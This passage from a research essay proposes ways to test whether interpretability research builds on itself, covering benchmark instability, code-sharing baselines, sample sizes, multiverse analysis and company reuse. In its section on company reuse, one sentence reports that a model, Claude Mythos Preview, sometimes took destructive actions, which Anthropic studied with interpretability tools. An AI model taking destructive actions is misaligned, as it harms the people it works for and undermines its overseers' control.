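Other researchers have used the benchmarks since. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) and *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) both report on MIB. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) and *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) report on AxBench, which has 500 concepts taken from a sparse autoencoder. Four of these show how much the tests vary:

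| Paper | Month in 2026 | Benchmark | How it used the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* | January | MIB | Tested one family of models and took rival methods' scores from the original paper |
| *Circuit Fingerprints* | February | MIB | Used MIB's metrics throughout, but its prompts for only two tasks |
| *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* | October | AxBench | Used 50 concepts and reported gains over the unsteered model |
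| *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* | November | AxBench | Used all 500 concepts, but different instructions and answers half as long |

Only the first of these could reuse published scores for competing methods, which is one of the main benefits of a benchmark. The last notes that its numbers aren't comparable with the AxBench leaderboard. Small choices like these can change the results. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* tried counting only the concepts on which every method still wrote fluent, relevant text. When it tightened that condition, one method's apparent gain rose from 96% to 119%, only because the method had done badly on the concepts that were dropped.

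Circuit scores are just as sensitive. *CircuitKIT* warns that they depend on how researchers disable the parts of the model outside the circuit, and that changing this choice alone can reverse the ranking of methods. By Hardt's standard this is a serious problem, since stable rankings made image benchmarks useful.

*SAEBench* (2025), the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, has a similar weakness. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran these tests five times on one Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the random seed. If the scores have a standard deviation of *s*, two dictionaries tested once each must differ by about 3.93*s* before the gap is unlikely to be chance. In one version of the targeted probe perturbation test, scores averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. A new dictionary would have to score about 0.083 higher, almost double,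 to show a real improvement.

In another version of the same test, scores fell during training, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. Chanin also trained four close variants of one design, each with three random seeds. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and on several of the others, a different variant scored best for each seed.

The measures also disagreed. Their rankings of very different dictionaries had an average correlation of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and the correlation fell to 0.08 for similar dictionaries. Most new designs are small changes to old ones, so a series of papers could each report an improvement on SAEBench without the field making progress. A better test is possible, since the most reliable one Chanin examined uses 113 datasets instead of the usual two to five.

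Chanin helped build SAEBench but also has an interest in promoting a rival benchmark, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). It generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features, so researchers can check directly whether a sparse autoencoder has found them. Lin and colleagues published results for five designs and promised to add results for new designs as they appear, which would create a running record like an early leaderboard.

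Other researchers have already used it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs in the same month that *SynthSAEBench* came out, although it measured feature recovery slightly differently. One design reproduced 89% of the variation in the activations, but the average similarity between its features and the true ones was only 0.49. Another reproduced 95% and reached 0.83. Researchers still need to find out whether the designs that perform best on artificial data also perform best on real models.

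People keep proposing new benchmarks. *CE-Bench* (2025) is another for sparse autoencoders. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) credits AxBench with making steering methods easier to compare, then proposes a replacement with concepts organised by level of detail. Tracking progress requires a benchmark that people keep using, even if each new one improves on the last. A useful measure would be the share of papers on circuits, steering and sparse autoencoders that report at least one score under a benchmark's original rules.

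### What is normal in machine learning

*Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) provides some baseline figures, drawn from 55,377 papers from five machine-learning and computer-vision conferences between 2021 and 2025. A language model found each paper's code link, a program downloaded the code, and the model then checked what it contained.

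They report that code sharing fell at every conference in 2025. Their detailed counts show a more mixed picture:

| Conference | Training code, previous edition | Training code, 2025 | Training or test code, previous edition | Training or test code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 49% | 47% | 53% | 53% |
| CVPR | 43% | 39% | 46% | 44% |
| ICML | 41% | 39% | 44% | 44% |
| ICCV | 46% | 35% | 48% | 41% |
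| NeurIPS | 47% | 36% | 51% | 49% |

Training code became less common at every conference, but the share of papers with any usable code barely changed at ICLR and ICML. Training code fell most at ICCV and NeurIPS, the last two conferences of the year. Hicsonmez and colleagues collected their citation counts in January 2026. If they checked for code at about the same time, some authors may not have released theirs yet, so the count is worth repeating before treating 2025 as a turning point.

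Papers with code had more than twice as many citations on average as papers without, so a sample of famous interpretability papers will probably show more code sharing than the field as a whole. The difference doesn't show that sharing code attracts citations, because stronger research groups may be more likely to share.

The study also counted repositories that acknowledge earlier ones, a rough sign of code reuse. The most acknowledged 20% of repositories received 81.5% of all acknowledgements. It would therefore be normal for machine learning if a few libraries, such as TransformerLens, accounted for most of the reuse in interpretability.

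The counts also suggest large differences between fields. At the two computer-vision conferences in 2025, the number of repositories with acknowledgements was about 59% of the number with usable code, compared with 32% at the other three conferences. Vision researchers may reuse more code, or they may be more careful to credit it. An interpretability figure of 45% would look low compared with the vision conferences but high compared with the other three.

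Differences in method can affect results as much as differences between fields. In *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, Zhou, Brunke and colleagues (2023) found code for more than 60% of NeurIPS papers from 2021, while a later study by Hicsonmez and colleagues found it for 38%. Zhou and colleagues searched for links, but Hicsonmez and colleagues required a working repository with code in it. A researcher can compare a baseline from one study with an interpretability figure from another only if both used the same rules.

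The best-known replication figure comes from a 2019 paper in which Edward Raff described attempts to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers without looking at their authors' code. According to a summary by Hicsonmez and colleagues, 63.5% of the attempts succeeded, meaning they reproduced at least 75% of a paper's claims. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped. Clear writing and informative pseudocode were the best predictors of success.

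This is not comparable to MechEvalAgent's failure rate of over 90%, which came from a much stricter rule. A fair comparison would apply Raff's rule to interpretability papers and include new attempts to reimplement papers from other fields, since AI agents have made this much easier since 2019.

### Matching the fields

Machine translation is a good benchmark-driven field for comparison because the ACL and EMNLP conferences have tracks for both translation and interpretability. Fairness research is a reasonable choice for the other comparison field. It involves experiments on trained models but has no single agreed score, partly because some definitions of fairness are incompatible. Learning theory has no dominant benchmark either, but many of its papers are proofs, so it would be a poor guide to how often researchers reuse code. Any paper on both the interpretability list and a comparison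 list should be removed from the comparison list.

Year and venue are the easiest to match. For each interpretability paper in the sample, a researcher can draw a random translation paper and a random fairness paper from the same conference and year. Most fields have no counterpart to interpretability's blog posts, so the comparison should use only conference papers, with informal work reported separately. For disruptiveness scores, Huang's study of ICLR submissions already covers other papers from the same venue.

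Size and growth are properties of whole fields, so matching individual papers doesn't account for them. Suppose two fields each published 100 papers last year, and every new paper builds on two papers from the year before. If one field publishes 100 papers this year, last year's papers are each built on twice on average. If the other publishes 300, the average is six times. The growing field then looks three times as cumulative, even though new papers in both fields build on the same number of earlier papers.

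One remedy is to count how many earlier papers each new paper builds on. If each new paper builds on two earlier ones in both fields, the count is the same for both, however fast they grow. This doesn't work for measures such as the outside reuse rate, which start from the older work. For those, a researcher can look for a period when the comparison field was about as large as interpretability is now and growing about as fast. That period may be ten years ago, when researchers shared code differently, so it makes sense to report this comparison alongside one that uses the same years for both fields.

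Computing needs matter because fewer groups can build on a paper if doing so takes a large cluster. Papers often state how many hours of computing their experiments took, and CVPR began accepting optional logs of this in 2026. Rough categories are enough. In this invented example, a researcher samples 100 papers from each field and counts how many of them an outside group built on within two years:

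| Field | Cheap experiments | Expensive experiments | All papers | With interpretability's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 28 of 70 (40%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 34% | 34% |
| Machine translation | 15 of 30 (50%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 29% | 41% |
| Fairness | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 28% | 27% |

Interpretability ranks first on the raw totals. But most of the translation papers involved expensive experiments, and outsiders rarely build on such papers in any of the three fields. The last column shows what each field's rate would be if 70% of its papers did not involve expensive experiments, as in interpretability. For translation, that is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%. After this adjustment, interpretability ranks behind translation and ahead of fairness.

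Both gaps are 7 percentage points, but with samples this small the margins of error are about 16 points for translation and 13 for fairness. Narrowing the translation margin to 5 points would take roughly ten times as many papers. That is a lot for people to read, but a classifier could process most of them if the researcher measured its error rates separately in each field.

A safe rule is to match papers across fields on what was fixed before they came out, such as venue and computing needs, and not on anything that could be part of how a field builds on itself. For example, comparing only papers that released code would hide any advantage one field gained by sharing more code. Matching on citation counts would cause the same problem, because papers that others build on collect more citations as a result.

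## Combining the measures into one test

Both sides of the dispute over interpretability can find a measure that favours them. A fairer test would combine several measures and compare the overall pattern with what rival accounts of the field predict. A team of three or four people could do this with five measures: lineage depth, the building-on rate, outside reuse, library survival, and replication followed by extension. Machine translation and fairness research, matched as described above, would be the baseline.

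### Three rival hypotheses

Under the accumulation hypothesis, later interpretability research depends on, corrects and extends both the tools and the findings of earlier research. Under the turnover hypothesis, new methods keep replacing old ones, and little of the earlier work stays in use. Under the tools-only hypothesis, researchers keep improving the field's libraries, dictionaries and methods but seldom build on the findings made with them.

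The tools-only hypothesis is worth taking seriously. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that mechanistic interpretability researchers don't yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. Two teams that explain the same mechanism may therefore struggle to tell whether they agree, but they can still use the same library.

| Measure, relative to the matched fields | Accumulation | Turnover | Tools only |
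|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage depth | Similar or deeper | Shallower | Similar or deeper for methods, shallower for findings |
| Building-on rate | Similar or higher | Lower | Similar, but mostly for tools and methods |
| Outside reuse | Similar or higher, with many second-order uses | Lower | Similar or higher, with few second-order uses |
| Library survival | Similar or longer | Shorter, and replacements drop old functions | Similar or longer |
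| Replication, then extension | Similar or more common | Rarer | Rarer |

Library survival alone can't separate accumulation from tools-only, and replication followed by extension alone can't separate turnover from tools-only, so the test combines them to separate all three. Long-lived libraries and frequent extension of replicated findings would point to accumulation. Long-lived libraries without frequent extension would point to tools-only, and low scores on both measures would point to turnover.

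Lineages provide a second check if the team labels each link by what it passes on. The link from the 2022 name-completion circuit to ACDC mainly passes on a method. A link to a paper that takes the circuit as given and explains something new about GPT-2 would pass on a finding.

Turnover needs a further check, because researchers may drop a method after a test exposes its faults. Someone should read the last few papers in each lineage that ended, and count the ending as correction if researchers dropped the method for that reason.

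If libraries were short-lived but researchers often extended replicated findings, the results would fit none of the three hypotheses. This could happen if every group had an AI model write its own tools but still relied on other groups' results. The team should say in advance that it would treat this pattern as evidence against all three hypotheses.

### Why an average would hide the answer

Suppose a field's ratios to the matched fields (all invented) are 1.6 for outside reuse, 1.4 for library survival, 1.0 for building-on rate, 0.6 for lineage depth and 0.4 for the rate of replication followed by extension. Their average is 1.0, the same as for a field that equalled the matched fields on every measure, although the first field looks like a clear case of tools-only.

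Averaging the measures would also count some facts more than once. One popular library can raise the building-on rate, outside reuse and library survival together, so agreement among those three is weaker evidence than agreement among independent measures would be.

### How many citations to read

Suppose 20% of citations between papers in one field build on the cited work, compared with 30% in another. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap (80% power) and only a 5% chance of reporting a gap if there is none. The number of citations it needs from each field is

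7.85 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 290.

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and error rate, the part in brackets reflects how much each sample varies by chance, and 0.1 is the difference between the two proportions. Distinguishing 20% from 25% would take nearly four times as many citations.

The formula assumes that the citations are independent, but citations from the same paper tend to be alike. The usual correction is to multiply the sample by

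1 + (citations per paper − 1) × correlation.

With ten citations per paper and an invented correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the team needs about 550 citations from 55 papers.

One citation from each of 290 papers would require the fewest labels, but the narrow list may not have that many papers. Khanbayov and Kurban counted only 140 papers labelled mechanistic interpretability from 2023 to 2025. At the same correlation, three citations from each of 116 papers would be enough. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that the topic could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027, so the shortage may not last.

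This is a manageable amount of reading. Three fields with 290 citations each make 870 citations, and at five minutes per label, two people would each need about 73 hours to label them all.

Replication followed by extension is harder to measure, because only replicated findings count. Distinguishing a 40% extension rate from a 60% one takes about 94 replicated findings per field. If researchers have replicated 15% of findings, the team would have to examine around 630 in each field to get that many. It takes less work to sample 80 extensions per field and check how many extend a replicated finding, which is enough to distinguish 20% from 40%.

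Failing to find a gap between two fields doesn't show that they are equal. The accumulation hypothesis predicts "similar or higher" scores, so the team has to decide beforehand how large a shortfall still counts as similar. If both true rates are 25%, a sample of about 290 citations per field has an 80% chance of ruling out a shortfall of 10 percentage points. Ruling out a shortfall of 5 points with the same chance takes nearly 1,200 citations per field.

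### Running every defensible analysis

Even with a large sample, the result can depend on the team's own choices, such as whether a baseline comparison counts as building on earlier work. In a multiverse analysis, the team runs every defensible combination of these choices and reports the spread of results. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) argue for this approach in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* because researchers can process the same raw data into many different data sets, each of which can lead to a different result.

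*Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who has three ways to measure something, two ways to process the data, three statistical models and two ways to fit them. These few choices produce 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 possible results, and an ordinary paper would report one.

*Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2025) applied the method to a dispute over the CD index. A 2019 paper in *Nature* found that small teams produce more disruptive research than large ones. A 2025 paper found the opposite after adjusting for citation inflation. But the two papers also differed in their data, citation windows and statistical models, so it was unclear which difference explained the conflicting results.

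Leibel and Bornmann ran 320 analyses on 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005, one for each combination of five versions of the index, four citation windows and four yes-or-no choices. Both published results reappeared, even though the analyses all used the same data. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 analyses (69%) and significantly more disruptive in 38. The other 60 showed no significant effect.

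Three choices caused most of the disagreement: which version of the index to use, whether to adjust for citation counts, and whether to compare each author's papers only with that author's other papers. Leibel and Bornmann then removed the options they considered harder to justify. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 58 of the 60 remaining analyses.

The average gap between a team of two and a team of seven was only about 5% of a standard deviation, compared with 30% between a typical author and one in the most disruptive tenth. A small-team advantage probably exists in these data, but it is too small to guide funding decisions.

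The 97% may also be somewhat too high. Papers with several authors entered these analyses several times, which makes results look more certain than they are. Leibel and Bornmann also narrowed the set after seeing how each choice affected the results. They gave reasons for every exclusion, but registering the exclusions in advance would have been more convincing.

### Choices to vary for interpretability

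Short and colleagues distinguish defensible analyses from equivalent ones, which answer the same question. In a memory test, for example, the share of correct answers and a score that corrects for a habit of answering "yes" are both defensible, but they measure different things. Including both in one multiverse would make the result look less stable than it is.

By this standard, the team should run a separate multiverse analysis for each of the five measures. It should also analyze the broad and narrow lists separately. Analyses with and without links between papers that share an author should be separate too, because excluding those links changes the question from whether researchers build on earlier work to whether they build on other people's work.

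Other choices can vary within a multiverse:

| Choice | Options | Measures affected |
|---|---|---|
| Papers found only by following citations | Keep or drop | All |
| Citations of blog and forum posts | Count or ignore | Building-on rate, lineage depth, replication then extension |
| Baselines | Count as building on earlier work or not | Building-on rate, lineage depth |
| Comparison period | Same years, or years when the fields were of similar size | All |
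| Computing needs | Adjust for them or not | All except library survival |
| Follow-up period | Two or three years | Lineage depth, outside reuse, replication then extension |
| Abandonment rule | 12 or 24 months without a fix or release | Library survival |

The first five choices affect the building-on rate, and each has two options, so there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Some may be impossible. For example, if papers from ten years ago don't state how much computing they used, the team can't adjust for it in the older period, which leaves 24 combinations.

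Suppose interpretability has the lower building-on rate in all 12 analyses that count baselines and the higher rate in all 12 that don't. The average gap might be close to zero, so it is more useful to report that the answer depends on whether baselines count. If interpretability has the lower rate in all 24, readers don't need to argue about these definitions. But the analyses share the same papers, so they are not independent confirmations, and an unrepresentative sample would bias them all.

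### Authors who adapt to the measures

A measure can lose its meaning once authors have a reason to raise it. If funders rewarded building-on citations, authors could write "we extend" where they now write "see also". They could already manipulate the CD index by leaving out references. Friends could load one another's dictionaries, and AI agents could replicate findings that nobody doubts.

Polished writing has already lost value as a signal in this way. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that preprints with more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a related result from 18,787 submissions, in which the link between a paper's acceptance and its later citations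 weakened.

If researchers adapted to the test, measures that are easy to raise would rise more than ones that are hard to raise. For example, building-on citations might increase while the amount of code that loads other people's artifacts stayed flat, or replications might become more common while almost none of them failed. The simplest defence is to start with papers published before the study was announced, because their authors can't have adapted to it. Reporting results only for whole fields would also leave individual authors with little to gain from adapting.

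### A flood of AI-assisted papers

arXiv received a record 40,363 submissions in September 2026. Contaldi (2026) found that papers outside computer science had run 17% above their earlier trend since December 2025, soon after the release of AI models that could work on their own for long periods. Submissions in mathematics doubled in a year. On 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month, but this had produced no visible fall by 23 October.

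AI research was already growing fast, at different rates in different areas, and didn't have this sudden jump. In the first nine months of 2026, submissions rose by 43% in the artificial intelligence category and by 19% in the language-processing category. Interpretability and machine translation may therefore no longer be growing at matching rates, even if a comparison matched them in 2024.

Publishing more papers can lower the share that researchers extend without reducing the amount of cumulative work. Suppose researchers extend 30 of the 100 papers published in one year and 45 of the 300 published two years later. The share falls from 30% to 15%, although the number of extended papers grows by half. Reporting both the number and the share would show this difference.

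Surveys lower the building-on rate because most of their citations are background. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) found 10,063 apparent surveys in arXiv's computer science categories from 2020 to 2024, and the number grew rapidly over that period. If 250 of a field's 1,000 internal citations build on the cited work, ten new surveys with 50 background citations each would cut the rate from 25% to 17%. The team should leave surveys out of the rate.

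AI assistance may also change what authors cite. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after authors started writing with language models, their references were on average about 0.4 years newer than those of comparable authors. This shift could be mistaken for turnover, but the evidence for it is uncertain because the researchers used a text detector to date each author's first use of AI. Contaldi notes that critics have shown that a similar method, used to estimate how much AI raises authors' output, yields an effect even with made-up starting dates.

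The Next Web reports a study in which one in 277 papers from early 2026 contained a fabricated reference, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Such references are still too rare to affect a field's average much, but a program that matches references to papers could link a fake title to a real paper and create a false link in a lineage.

Following a fixed set of research groups that published regularly before 2023 is a better check than removing AI-assisted papers. If those groups' building-on rate holds steady while the field's rate falls, newcomers explain the fall. Removing AI-assisted papers would be unreliable, because detectors become less accurate as models and writing habits change. It would also be wrong in principle, because an AI-assisted paper can build on earlier work as well as any other. The team should also hand-label citations from every year, in case the way papers word their citations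 has changed.

### Reuse inside companies

Companies can rely on interpretability research without leaving any public trace. Anthropic used attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It also used sparse autoencoder features, along with directions for emotions and personality traits, to study why a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, sometimes took destructive actions. Outsiders know this because Anthropic described it in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again has a section on analyses of the model's internals.

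These cases are good evidence that a company uses the methods, but weaker evidence that the field builds on itself, because Anthropic developed many of those methods. They also don't show how much the company relies on outside libraries. Public dictionaries are of little use for a company's private models, so the unseen reuse probably involves methods and libraries more than dictionaries.

Companies may be making less of their research public. According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the company introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that even some relatively open developers had stopped disclosing information they used to share. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.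 If interpretability research moves into companies faster than fairness research does, its scores on the public measures will fall further than those of fairness research, and the field will seem to be replacing its earlier work instead of building on it.

One warning sign would be a library whose public use declines while company employees keep reporting bugs and proposing fixes. Another would be system cards that mention methods that public research seems to have stopped building on. The team should search system cards for named methods but report the results separately, because the comparison fields may have no similar documents.

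Harvard and the Linux Foundation counted private use of open-source software in a census, using data from firms that scan companies' code for security and licensing problems. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Usage Trends and Security Challenges Revealed in New Study* describes more than 12 million observations of open-source libraries at over 10,000 companies. Wheeler (2024), in *Now available*, warns that the census undercounts system packages because the data come from scans of applications. The census would probably also miss much interpretability work, since researchers often run their analyses in scripts that never become part of a product.

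A small team couldn't organise a census like that, but it could ask each major AI company which libraries, methods and artifacts from a fixed list its staff had used in the past year. A trusted third party could collect the answers and publish only totals, so that no company would have to reveal its plans.

The companies' survey answers would turn the single reuse rate into a range. Suppose outsiders have publicly reused 8 of 20 artifacts (40%), and companies report privately using three more. The rate including private use is then at least 11 of 20 (55%). If the matched fields have a rate of 50% after the same survey, interpretability appears to trail them when only its public reuse is counted, but to lead when private use is included. The upper limit is unknown if some companies decline to answer, so the team should also calculate how much unreported reuse would reverse its conclusion.
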